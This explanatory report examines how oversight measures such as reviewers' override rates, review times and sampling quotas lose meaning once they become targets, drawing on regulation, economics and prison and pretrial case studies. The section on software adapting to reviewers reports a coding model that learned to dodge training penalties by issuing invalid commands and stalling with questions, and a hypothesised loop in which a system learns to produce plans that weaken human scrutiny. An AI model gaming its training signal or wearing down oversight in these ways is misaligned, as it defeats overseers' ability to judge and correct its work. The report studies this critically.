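# Goodhart effects when oversight measures become targets for reviewers

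## How human review is measured, and what Goodhart's law says

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what software has recommended about someone (on a loan, a benefit payment or a job application, for example) and can change it. Organisations that rely on this review want to know how well it works, and the easiest evidence to get is a few numbers from the software's log. Problems start when managers judge people by those numbers. Social scientists and economists have written about this effect, commonly known as Goodhart's law, since the 1970s.

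A *reviewer* is a person who checks a recommendation or decision, made by a machine or by another person, and can let it stand or change it. For example, a hiring manager is a reviewer when software scores job applications and recommends which candidates to reject, and the manager clicks to accept or change each recommendation. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, shows how uneven review can be within one hiring process. The hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but another candidate is rejected on a low automated score, with a click as the only human contribution. These two reviews would look the same in a log that records only who clicked and when.

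Suppose the reviewer handles 200 applications in a week. A manager can see three numbers in the log. The first is the *override rate*, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the software's recommendation, or *overrides* it. The reviewer did this 8 times, so the rate is 4 percent. The second is the time from opening a case to clicking, which was typically 40 seconds. The third is the number of cases sampled, meaning those a colleague checked a second time, which was 10.

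There are decent reasons to collect all three measures. A reviewer who never overrides may have slipped into automation bias, the habit of relying on a system's output without questioning it. Very short review times are a warning because nobody reads a job application in three seconds. Only second checks involve looking at the decisions themselves. But none of the three directly measures how carefully someone reviewed a decision.

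Start with overrides. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer changes by mistake. The override rate *r* is then

r = e × c + (1 − e) × f

and the manager sees only *r*. A rate of 4 percent fits a reviewer who faced 10 wrong recommendations among the 200 and caught 8. It fits equally well a reviewer who faced 40, caught 8 and let 32 through. It also fits someone who changed 8 recommendations at random and who, with 10 mistakes in the pile, would on average have corrected fewer than one of them.

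Review time has a different weakness, because the clock runs while a case is open, whether or not anyone is reading it. An experienced reviewer may also settle an easy case quickly and well. A long day of checking doesn't guarantee attention either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight itself wears down the overseer.

Sampling does better, provided that the second checker actually re-examines each case. If the first reviewer left 2 mistakes uncorrected among the 200, a random sample of 10 has about one chance in ten of including either of them. If the reviewer left 32, the chance of including at least one is about five in six. Over a few weeks, modest samples can therefore distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one. The number of cases sampled can't do this, because it is the same whether the second checker reopened each file or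 merely agreed with the first reviewer.

Better evidence would come from an *independent outcome*, a result that neither the reviewer nor their managers control, such as a later court ruling on a rejected candidate's claim. Such rulings come late and cover few cases, while the log is available immediately. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), a paper on designing measures and incentives, lists this reliance on easily available data first among the ways measurement goes wrong, because what is easy to measure is rarely what is important.

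### Goodhart, Campbell and the popular sentence

Here, a *measure* is a number that someone collects to learn how review is going. It becomes a *target* when someone is rewarded, punished or judged by its value. Several people founded the literature on what happens then, and they did not all claim the same thing.

Charles Goodhart made his remark in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. Policymakers had observed fairly stable statistical relations between interest rates and the growth of the money supply, and hoped to use them to guide policy. Goodhart argued that such regularities tend to collapse once the authorities put pressure on them for purposes of control. This can happen without anyone cheating, because banks and borrowers behave differently under new rules. A relation observed before policymakers relied on it is therefore a poor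 guide to what happens afterward. Manheim reads Goodhart in the same way, and calls the remark a precursor of the Lucas critique, the argument that economic relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who worked on the evaluation of public programmes, was concerned with how people behave. Campbell's law, also from the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. If the indicator is the override rate, the manager can no longer use it to judge how careful reviewers are, and a reviewer trying to manage the rate decides some applications differently, which harms candidates. Manheim thinks Campbell had the idea first, though it is named after Goodhart.

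Goodhart did not write the sentence usually quoted as Goodhart's law. Keith Hoskin, writing about accountability in 1996, put it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, in an essay on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording most people now quote: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

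These versions are much stronger than what Goodhart wrote. Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure for control. Hoskin's version applies to "every" measure, and Strathern's also leaves out "tends to". Britain's experience with the money supply cannot support a rule that general. The difference matters for the review of decisions because making an override rate a target might destroy the information in it, dilute it, or even improve the work for a while if reviewers had been inattentive. Evidence is needed to tell which of these happens. This report therefore uses *Goodhart effect* more narrowly, to mean the partial or complete loss of a measure's connection with what it was meant to show, once it is used as a target.

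*Gaming* means meeting a target in ways that do not improve the work the target stands for. It is one cause of a Goodhart effect, but not the only one, as two of Manheim's examples show. Height correlates with basketball skill, but among the tallest people the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. Anyone who selects hard on height therefore gets less skill than the overall correlation predicts, even though no one has gamed the measure. Similarly, a manager who promoted the reviewers with the highest override rates would pick up people who had drawn odd cases or who simply like to disagree. Gaming does occur in the other example, in which a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Pupils then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning.

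### What regulators ask organisations to record

Organisations have a legal reason to keep these numbers. UK law requires special safeguards for significant decisions about a person, such as refusing them a benefit or a job, if no human was meaningfully involved. An organisation that says a human was involved has to be able to show it.

The ICO's general guidance on AI, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, is the most explicit about counting. It describes an analysis of why, and how many times, a reviewer accepted or rejected the system's output as a key part of effective risk monitoring. If monitoring reports show that reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat the decisions as solely automated. The ICO's audit toolkit is more detailed. According to its *Human review* section, organisations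 should log each override with the reasons for it, give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time, and record the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerance they will use when testing the system. The ICO leaves organisations to set all the figures.

That AI guidance rests on Article 22 of the UK GDPR (the UK's data protection regulation), an article Parliament has since replaced. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), and the ICO published draft guidance on them on 31 March. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, human involvement is meaningful when, in every case, a trained person with authority to alter the decision considers the relevant data and can affect the outcome. Ad hoc spot checks are not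 enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Organisations should record how the human took part. The guidance again sets no required rate, time or sample. The draft will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which opened it to consultation.

The ICO's companion page on contested automated decisions, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), tells organisations to monitor the results of human review, because reviewers who regularly change decisions on challenge may be uncovering a fault in the system. Together with the warning about routine agreement, this gives a compliance officer reason to worry about both a low override rate, which may mean that the review is a formality, and a high one, which may mean that the system is broken. Both warnings are sensible, and they apply to somewhat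 different groups of cases, but a reader who wants to be safe will conclude that a moderate rate is best. The ICO gives no figure for such a rate, so organisations can set their own.

European Union law is less specific about what to count. The human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page (consolidated text of 27 July 2026), requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to monitor the system's operation, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 doesn't require reviews to be logged, and it sets no override rate or review time. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing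 and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor how the systems operate and keep their automatically generated logs for at least six months. Those logs record the system's activity rather than the reviewers', but they give a manager much of the data needed to judge the reviewers.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

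The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as part of its TechDispatch series. The technical paper offers no legal interpretation, but it recommends regular external audits. The first thing it lists for auditors to check is how far operators rely uncritically on the system. Its example is VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An outside audit found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS notes that such close agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether officers were exercising their own judgement. In the formula above, *r* was 5 percent, but the audit figure alone is not enough to determine *e* and *c*. The EDPS does not say what rate of agreement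 would have been acceptable.

### How a measure becomes a target without a decision

Some organisations set targets openly. Prison classification, where staff review a security score from a points form with no AI involved, has an explicit standard for overrides. In most offices that review automated decisions, a measure probably becomes a target without anyone announcing it, and the hiring reviewer example shows the steps.

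The ICO expects organisations to analyse acceptances and rejections, so a compliance team might chart them weekly, with a line for each reviewer. At this stage the figures are still a measure rather than a target, and they are useful because they can show changes such as a sudden fall in overrides after a software update.

However, 4 percent means little on its own, so someone soon adds a benchmark to the chart, usually the team average or last year's figure. Matching the average doesn't show that someone is reviewing correctly, because the whole team may be rubber-stamping. Even so, a reviewer at 1 percent on a team that averages 6 percent now looks like an outlier, and colleagues can see it.

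Managers don't have time to read every line, so the next step is to set the software to flag any reviewer whose override rate is below 2 percent or above 15. The ICO's AI guidance recommends something broadly similar for risk. Under it, organisations should keep risk within "target levels" and have a process for acting quickly when outcomes go beyond them, by assessing compliance and perhaps stepping up human scrutiny. The override rate is only a proxy for risk, but it is already on the chart. Reviewers learn that they can avoid a conversation about their rate by overriding 2.1 percent of cases instead of 1.9.

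The number becomes a target at the last step, the appraisal. A line manager assessing a reviewer's year of work finds few other figures on file and mentions the alerts. The reviewer is then judged by the number, although nobody decided that 2 percent was the right amount of disagreement with the software. The same can happen one level up, when a head of department has to explain the team's chart to a board or an auditor.

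The evidence is stronger for the early steps of this path, which follow from what regulators ask for, than for the appraisal, which is a prediction about how offices behave. Regulators are also asking for more. DLA Piper, a law firm, reports that the checklist on human oversight issued by the EDPS (2026) in May includes questions about whether organisations have logs and key performance indicators. The appraisal would partly go against official advice. The ICO wants reviewers to be confident that no one will penalise them for overriding, and the EDPS makes the same point about fear of consequences from an employer. Neither warning clearly covers a reviewer who gets a poor appraisal for overriding too little.

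The three numbers in the log can become four kinds of target. The override rate can become an *override band*, a stated range, such as 5 to 15 percent, within which the rate is expected to fall. Review time can become two conflicting targets. A *minimum-time rule* requires each review to last at least a set time, while a *throughput target* requires a set number of cases per hour, day or year, which limits how long a reviewer can spend on each case. Second checks can become a *sampling quota*, the number or share of cases that must get a second check.

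## Why a target changes what reviewers do

A reviewer has limited attention each day, and much of the work an employer wants, such as a close reading that ends in agreement with the software, doesn't show up in a log. Economists have a standard account of what happens when an employer rewards only the part of a job that is recorded.

### Rewarding one part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who does several tasks for an employer who can measure only some of them. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would then neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test. The paper works out when the opponents would be right.

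The model also applies to review. Let *t₁* be the reviewer's effort on work that shows up in the figures, such as recording overrides and writing up the reasons. Let *t₂* be effort on work that doesn't, mainly reading files closely, including the many that turn out to be fine. Let *C(t₁, t₂)* be the fatigue and lost time that this effort causes the reviewer. The employer rewards each unit of *t₁* but not *t₂*. People do some unrewarded work anyway, up to the point where more of it becomes a burden.

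If the employer raises the reward, *t₁* goes up. The conditions in the paper imply that *t₂* then moves as follows:

change in t₂ = − (C₁₂ / C₂₂) × change in t₁

Here *C₂₂*, which is always positive, is how quickly close reading gets more tiring as the reviewer does more of it. *C₁₂* is how much an extra unit of visible work adds to the burden of the next unit of reading. A stronger reward for overrides therefore takes effort away from reading when *C₁₂* > 0, as when writing up overrides uses the same hours and concentration that reading needs. If *C₁₂* is negative, perhaps because justifying one override makes the next file easier to read critically, the reward increases both kinds of work.

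The employer's best reward for visible work is proportional to B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂, where *B₁* and *B₂* are the value to the employer of a little more visible work and a little more reading. When reading is valuable and the two tasks compete strongly, the best reward can be zero or negative. The employer should then not reward visible work at all, even though it is useful.

In the extreme case, the burden of the work depends only on the total attention the worker gives the two tasks, *t₁* + *t₂*. Any reward for the measured task, however small, then draws all the effort there, because an hour on either task is equally burdensome and only the measured one is rewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, a fixed wage is better than any reward tied to the measure. On a fixed wage, the worker is willing to put in a normal amount of effort and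 doesn't mind how it is divided, so can follow instructions.

That result depends on the worker's indifference. Many reviewers care whether a claimant gets the right decision, so a small reward would shift only some of their attention. The model also assumes that the reward rises steadily with the measure. With an override band, however, a reviewer well inside the band gains nothing from another override, so the incentive mostly affects reviewers near the edges.

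The paper's evidence is indirect, and none of it involves AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which found that difficulty in measuring a salesperson's results was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of independent agents on commission. That fits the theory, but it concerns the arrangements firms choose, not how workers respond to a target. They also mention one documented case of a worker cheating, in which a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 after giving students the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

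### Four ways for a measure and its goal to come apart

Competition for effort is only one way a measure can become disconnected from its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants by what causes the disconnection. An imaginary review office can illustrate each.

The basketball example illustrates regressional Goodhart. In review work, luck alone can produce this effect. Suppose twenty reviewers each face 50 wrong recommendations in a quarter and have an even chance of catching each one. The top scorer will typically catch about 32 and the bottom scorer about 18, although all twenty are equally good. If the manager gives the top scorer a bonus, that person will probably catch about 25 the next quarter. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure.

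In extremal Goodhart, pressure pushes the measure outside the range in which anyone has observed its relation to the goal. Suppose reviews in an office take between one and four minutes, and the slower reviewers catch more errors. The manager concludes that everyone should take twenty minutes, although nobody there has seen a review that long. A careful reader may find every error by the sixth minute, so the linear relation seen in short reviews wouldn't hold for longer ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. There may also be what they call a change in regime, where a different process produces the very long times, such as reviewers leaving files open while they are away, which may account for most of them.

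Causal Goodhart comes from the manager's own intervention. If experienced reviewers are both quicker and more accurate, speed is a fair guide to accuracy. When the manager then staffs the whole office with experienced people, accuracy may well improve, but the remaining differences in speed mostly reflect who drew the easy cases, so speed is no longer much use for judging anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the overall result need not be worse than before. In a cruder version, the manager sets the measure directly. If the length of the written reasons used to show who had read the file, it stops doing so once the manager has the software attach a standard paragraph to every override.

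Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own. That party may act before the manager chooses, which is the form closest to Campbell's law. For example, a vendor that expects the office to keep the tool reviewers override least can word its recommendations to be hard to disagree with. The manager's incentive can also create the problem. This is called the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a reviewer who also enters the case data and gets credit for each error corrected could leave a few errors in the file to correct later.

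Only this last variant involves gaming, though the variants often occur together.

### When the damage is strong, weak or benign

A measure can lose information while the work it stands for continues to improve, or the work can get worse as the number goes up. To separate these possibilities, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

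M = G + ξ

where *G* is the goal and *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy, meaning everything else that moves the number. For a league table of reviewers, *G* could be the care each one takes and *ξ* the overrides that have nothing to do with care. Pressure on the measure means keeping only those whose *M* is above some bar, and then raising the bar. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak if further pressure is useless for the goal and strong if it is harmful.

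Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, refine this into four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, *M* stays correlated with *G* however high the bar is set, and *G* rises to its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation fades but *G* still rises to its maximum, so the table can no longer be used to rank the reviewers at the top, though they are all very good. In the weak case, average *G* stays below its maximum. In the strong case, it falls to its minimum, and the top of the table is full of the least careful reviewers.

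Which outcome occurs depends partly on how often the goal *G* and the discrepancy *ξ* take very large values, which statisticians describe as the weight of their tails. Extreme values almost never occur in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but occur now and then in a heavy-tailed one. If only the goal is heavy-tailed, a very high score must come largely from real merit, and there is no Goodhart effect. If both are light-tailed, the effect is benign. If only the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, a very high score almost certainly comes from the discrepancy, and more pressure stops helping. If both are heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

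How selective anyone can safely be when using a measure can depend heavily on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give rough limits for a measure that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the measure would remain useful even for picking out the top one in a billion. With a heavy-tailed discrepancy, their rule of thumb is to be no more selective than the top 14 percent.

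The effect also depends on whether the goal and the discrepancy are related. If the discrepancy is heavy-tailed but independent of the goal, the top scorers are ordinary reviewers whose discrepancies happen to be large, which is the weak case. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the largest discrepancies go with the smallest values of *G*. Raising the threshold then selects for low *G*, and the average *G* of those selected falls towards zero. Surprisingly, in this example it falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail.

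For normally distributed quantities they give a formula. Write *V* for the variance of the goal, *W* for the variance of the discrepancy and *c* for the covariance between them. When the bar *m* is high,

average G above the bar ≈ m × (V + c) / (V + W + 2c)

If goal and discrepancy are unrelated and vary equally, raising the bar by one point adds half a point of *G*. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the effect is benign whenever *V* is larger than *W*. Otherwise, the gain per point can turn negative, because *c* can fall below −*V*. In an office, this would mean that padding varies more between reviewers than care does and that the least careful reviewers pad by far the most. A higher override rate would then indicate less care, even without heavy tails.

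Neither paper tests its model on workplace data, and the theorems describe a measure that can rise without limit, whereas an override rate can't exceed 100 percent. The theorems still identify what a manager would need to know. Good reviewing can produce only as many overrides as there are real errors in the cases. Padding can produce many more, since an arbitrary override may take a single click. The mathematics can't establish whether the careless reviewers are the ones who pad, because that depends on the people involved.

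### A worked example with 1,000 recommendations

Most override targets set a fixed rate rather than calling for the highest possible one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's job as signal detection, the problem of telling a faint signal from background noise. Two separate properties matter. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and the threshold is how suspicious they have to be before they act.

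Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer's suspicion is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for right recommendations and 2 for wrong ones. The reviewer overrides a recommendation whenever suspicion exceeds 2. Half of the wrong recommendations pass that threshold, so the reviewer catches 25 errors. About 2.3 percent of the 950 right recommendations also pass it, so the reviewer wrongly overrides about 22. The override rate is 4.7 percent.

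The manager now asks for 10 percent. The first three rows below show this reviewer before and after the change, and the remaining rows show two other reviewers.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Good decisions spoiled | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 2.0 | 25 | 22 | 4.7% |
| Original, threshold lowered to 1.5 | 35 | 63 | 9.8% |
| Original, threshold 2.0 plus arbitrary overrides | 26 | 72 | 9.8% |
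| Sharper (mean 3 for wrong cases), threshold 2.0 | 42 | 22 | 6.4% |
| Sharper, threshold lowered to 1.6 | 46 | 52 | 9.8% |
| Duller (mean 1 for wrong cases), threshold 1.37 | 18 | 81 | 9.9% |

Four of these rows have rates just under 10 percent, but the numbers of errors caught are 18, 26, 35 and 46. As with the hiring reviewer's 4 percent, the rate doesn't show how good the review is. It can also make a good reviewer look bad. The sharper reviewer at the original threshold catches 42 errors and spoils no more good decisions than the original reviewer did, but misses the target by a wide margin.

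Lowering the threshold is not necessarily gaming. The original reviewer catches ten more errors that way, but spoils a little over four good decisions for each. If an uncaught error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled good decision, the reviewer was too cautious before and the target improves matters, but it makes things worse if the two are equally harmful. The sharper reviewer spoils between seven and eight good decisions for each extra error caught, because there are few errors left to find.

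Overriding recommendations at random does more harm than good unless missing an error is far worse than reversing a correct recommendation. Of the 953 recommendations the original reviewer left alone, only 25 were wrong, so overriding another 51 at random would catch one or two errors and reverse about 50 correct recommendations. But it requires no reading and produces the same override rate as lowering the threshold, so a reviewer short of time has the incentive Holmstrom and Milgrom describe to do it.

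A target might also make the reviewer sharper. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, lists poor motivation as one reason overseers may miss cues. If the original reviewer's problem was inattention, the pressure of a target could in principle turn them into the sharper one. The override rate would then rise from 4.7 to 6.4 percent, and the manager would still record a failure.

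Thresholds can also move when nobody has set a target. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection to AI decision-support tools and argues that the usual evaluations of accuracy and agreement with the AI don't show whether a tool's design has shifted its users' threshold. People using what the paper calls hypothesis-driven tools kept thresholds similar to those of people with no AI help. A shifted threshold is therefore another possible reason for a change in the override rate after a software update.

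### When the software adapts to its reviewers

The example assumes that errors keep looking the way they do. That may not hold if developers train the system under review on reviewers' responses. Developers often do this with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person for approval along the way.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that training a system on reviewers' approvals could create a feedback loop. An alert reviewer studies a plan and may withhold approval, while a tired one approves quickly if the explanation reads well. If training counts both reviewers' approvals as success, the system could come, over many rounds, to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next review still more superficial. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the approvals developers can count are not the same as the correct,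 well-scrutinised actions they want.

In the worked example, the loop would lower the mean suspicion that wrong recommendations arouse. If that mean fell from 2 to 1 and the reviewer kept the threshold at 2.0, the reviewer would catch 8 errors instead of 25. The override rate would drop from 4.7 to 3 percent, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the software.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a potential risk in a position paper, but they don't report a system in which it has happened. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a theoretical reason to take it seriously. They think feedback between an algorithm and the people it affects might itself produce heavy-tailed discrepancies. Their evidence is a very simplified simulation of a recommender system that changes its user's preferences.

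*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar case in programming. The company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses, producing a new version as often as every five hours. Composer twice learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both habits and changed the training.

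This shows that a system trained on people's reactions can learn to manage those reactions, but not that errors become harder to see as a result, which is the step Mitchell and colleagues fear. Composer avoided being judged rather than making bad edits look good, and its users were programmers working on their own code, not reviewers of decisions about other people.

Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about training on real users than on simulated tasks. They think people trying to get something done are hard to fool, so each attempted trick works as a bug report. In a comparison test of one updated version, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. These results are encouraging, but both measures would also move this way if users were noticing fewer faults. The optimism is justified as long as users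 notice the faults, and Mitchell and colleagues doubt that tired overseers will.

One response is to monitor the reviewers more closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, whether disagreement declines over a long session, and whether the reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data for performance evaluation, and that the new measures are also subject to Goodhart's law. A reviewer who knows that the software counts requests for information can open every attachment without reading any of them. Mitchell and colleagues leave how best to use such monitoring to further work.

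## Limits on how often reviewers may override

The clearest published standard for overrides comes from American prisons. When someone enters prison, staff score them on factors such as their current conviction, past violence and age. The total corresponds to a custody level, from minimum to maximum security, but a classification officer can override it by placing the person higher or lower. In *Objective Prison Classification*, a guide from the US National Institute of Corrections, Hardyman and Austin (2021) give the general standard that discretionary overrides should determine the custody levels of 5 to 15 percent of a prison population, with about half moving people up and half down.

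### The reasoning behind 5 to 15 percent

Hardyman and Austin assume that no form classifies every prisoner correctly, so staff must be free to depart from it. They see risks in both high and low override rates. Staff who use overrides badly can undermine consistency, one of the main reasons for having a form. Staff who rarely override may not be using their professional judgement, in which case some prisoners will be placed at the wrong level.

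Both worries are sensible, but they would justify a band of 2 to 8 percent, or 10 to 30 percent, just as well. Hardyman and Austin cite no data for the 5 and 15 percent limits, or for the even split between upward and downward overrides. The figures may reflect experience, since both have advised many prison systems, but readers cannot check this.

A fixed band also does not adjust for how accurate the form is. Even a perfect reviewer's override rate would fall below the band if the form misplaced 3 percent of prisoners, and far above it if the form misplaced 25 percent.

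Some forms misplace large numbers of people. According to Hardyman and Austin, most American classification systems were designed around men and tend to put women at higher custody levels than their behaviour in prison warrants. In the early 2000s the most popular remedy was to keep the form and let staff override it for women. Hardyman and Austin accept this only as a stopgap. While this remedy is in use, careful officers in a women's prison would override often, and mostly downward. A manager who held them to overriding 15 percent of cases, split evenly between upward and downward, would be asking them to leave some women in needlessly strict custody.

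Hardyman and Austin also list high override rates among the reasons to re-examine a classification system, so they treat the rate as a measure of the classification form. The standard for override rates describes a whole prison population. It becomes a target for reviewers when a manager applies it to individual reviewers.

The band also leaves out many departures from the score. Severson (2024), in *Snapshot Analysis of The New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population*, examined the records of people in that state's prisons on 14 February 2024. Staff had overridden the score for 76 percent of those who had only an initial classification and 58 percent of those who had since been reclassified. More than nine in ten of these overrides were mandatory and moved people to a higher custody level. As a result, only 4 percent of the first group were at the lowest custody level, although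 65 percent had scored at that level.

The score determined fewer than a quarter of New Mexico's initial placements, yet officers there look restrained, or even too reluctant to override, when measured against the standard's range. This is because the standard counts only discretionary overrides, which made up at most about 6 percent of the state's initial classifications and 2 percent of its reclassifications.

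### How officers in Virginia can get round a cap

Virginia sets only an upper limit. Its pretrial officers write reports that judges read before deciding whether to release people under arrest until trial. The officer interviews the defendant in jail and scores a list of risk factors. A fixed points formula, with no machine learning, turns the score into a risk level, and a grid combines that level with the charge to recommend release or detention. The officer can override the recommendation by giving the court a short written justification. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15 percent of recommendations.

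Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied how such rules work in practice. She interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend bail hearings. One officer told her nobody should ever override the tool. Another, in a neighbouring jurisdiction, overrode it so freely that state officials asked him about it. They never sanctioned him, but he understood that they occasionally reviewed his compliance rate.

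Riley points out that officers can easily get around the cap by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court in writing without recording an override. The judge learns of the disagreement, but it doesn't count toward the 15 percent. This is a mild form of evasion, because the remarks may help the judge as much as a formal override would. But the state can no longer tell from the override rate how often its officers disagree with the tool. Riley doesn't report how many officers write remarks to avoid the cap.

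Another officer described a practice that was harder to detect. When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, this officer would go back and change the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually didn't, but when it did, the officer sometimes gave the defendant the benefit of the change.

The scoring rules leave officers room to change answers. In one Virginia office, an officer counted any regular work of 20 hours a week as employment, while a colleague required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Riley doesn't link the changed answers to the cap on overrides, and officers might change answers even without a cap.

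She sorts override behaviour along four dimensions. *Formality* is how far conventions, rules or policies govern it. *Traceability* is whether it leaves a record, and whether that record points to a particular officer. *Observability* is who can see it, such as a judge or the public. *Enforceability* is whether it breaks an explicit rule. Her account suggests roughly these answers for Virginia:

| Behaviour | Formality | Traceability | Observability | Enforceability |
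|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording an override | High | On record, with reasons | The court and the state | Breaks a rule above 15 percent |
| Writing remarks without an override | Moderate | On record, but outside the override rate | The court | Breaks no explicit rule |
| Changing an answer to move the recommendation | None | The new answer looks like any other | Usually only the officer | Breaks the scoring rules if the answer is false, which vague definitions make hard to prove |

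A cap discourages only the behaviour in the top row. Suppose an officer disagrees with 22 recommendations out of 100 and records 15 overrides. For the other 7, the officer can let the recommendation stand, let it stand but write remarks, or change an answer so that the tool recommends what the officer wanted. The override rate is 15 percent under all three options, but the third also makes the record false, because it shows the officer and the tool agreeing. Anyone who studies overrides to find the tool's weak points will miss these cases, and researchers who later test its predictions will be using altered answers.

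Riley's interviews give some evidence that staff express their disagreement in other ways when they can't formally override. In jurisdictions with no formal override policy, staff found more creative ways to override. In one place, the head of pretrial services built relationships with the judges, partly by bringing cake to their meetings, and found a way to add her supervisors' written narratives to the case documents. Kentucky has moved scoring to state-run call centres and uses a tool that needs no interview, so local officers have little chance to adjust the answers. But they still write investigative reports, which give them plenty of room to persuade a judge. None of this shows how much disagreement a 15 percent cap displaces, since Riley didn't count cases or compare officers before and after a cap.

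An Australian survey that did not involve AI gives a rough idea of how often staff misuse such tools. *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools* (Schaefer and Williamson, 2018) asked probation and parole staff how they completed and used risk assessments. According to a Colorado Probation research brief of the same title, 75 of the 125 people emailed replied. About 33 percent of respondents said they completed assessments carelessly, and 25 percent said they minimised, exaggerated or manipulated the information. More than half had made decisions that were stricter or more lenient than the tool recommended.

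The survey's 25 percent figure represents about 19 of 75 people, all volunteers describing their own conduct. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 15 and 35 percent. Emotionally exhausted staff were 2.5 times as likely to use the tools improperly, so tiredness may explain much of the problem. The brief doesn't mention any limit on overrides. The survey is therefore evidence that some staff alter what goes into an assessment, but it is still only a prediction that a cap makes them do it more.

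### Investigating a high rate instead of forbidding it

The Minnesota Department of Corrections' draft *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy*, which has no effective date, sets a softer rule for probation and other community supervision. Staff would assess people with a standard questionnaire, again without AI, and agencies would document, approve and track overrides. An override rate above 20 percent of cases "should prompt further investigation into the appropriate use of overrides".

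Under a cap, an officer with an override rate of 21 percent has broken a rule, whatever the reasons, while a trigger like Minnesota's requires the officer to explain the rate. The explanation may be an unusual caseload or a fault in the questionnaire. The officer has less reason to hide honest disagreement, and it stays on the record, where it can help someone improve the tool.

An override rate that triggers an investigation distorts officers' decisions less than a cap does, but how much less depends on what the investigation is like. Virginia has a cap on paper, yet an officer who overrode freely was only questioned, not penalized, which is how a trigger is supposed to work. But if an investigation is unpleasant, or comes up in an appraisal, officers will treat a 20 percent trigger as a cap and try to stay at 19.

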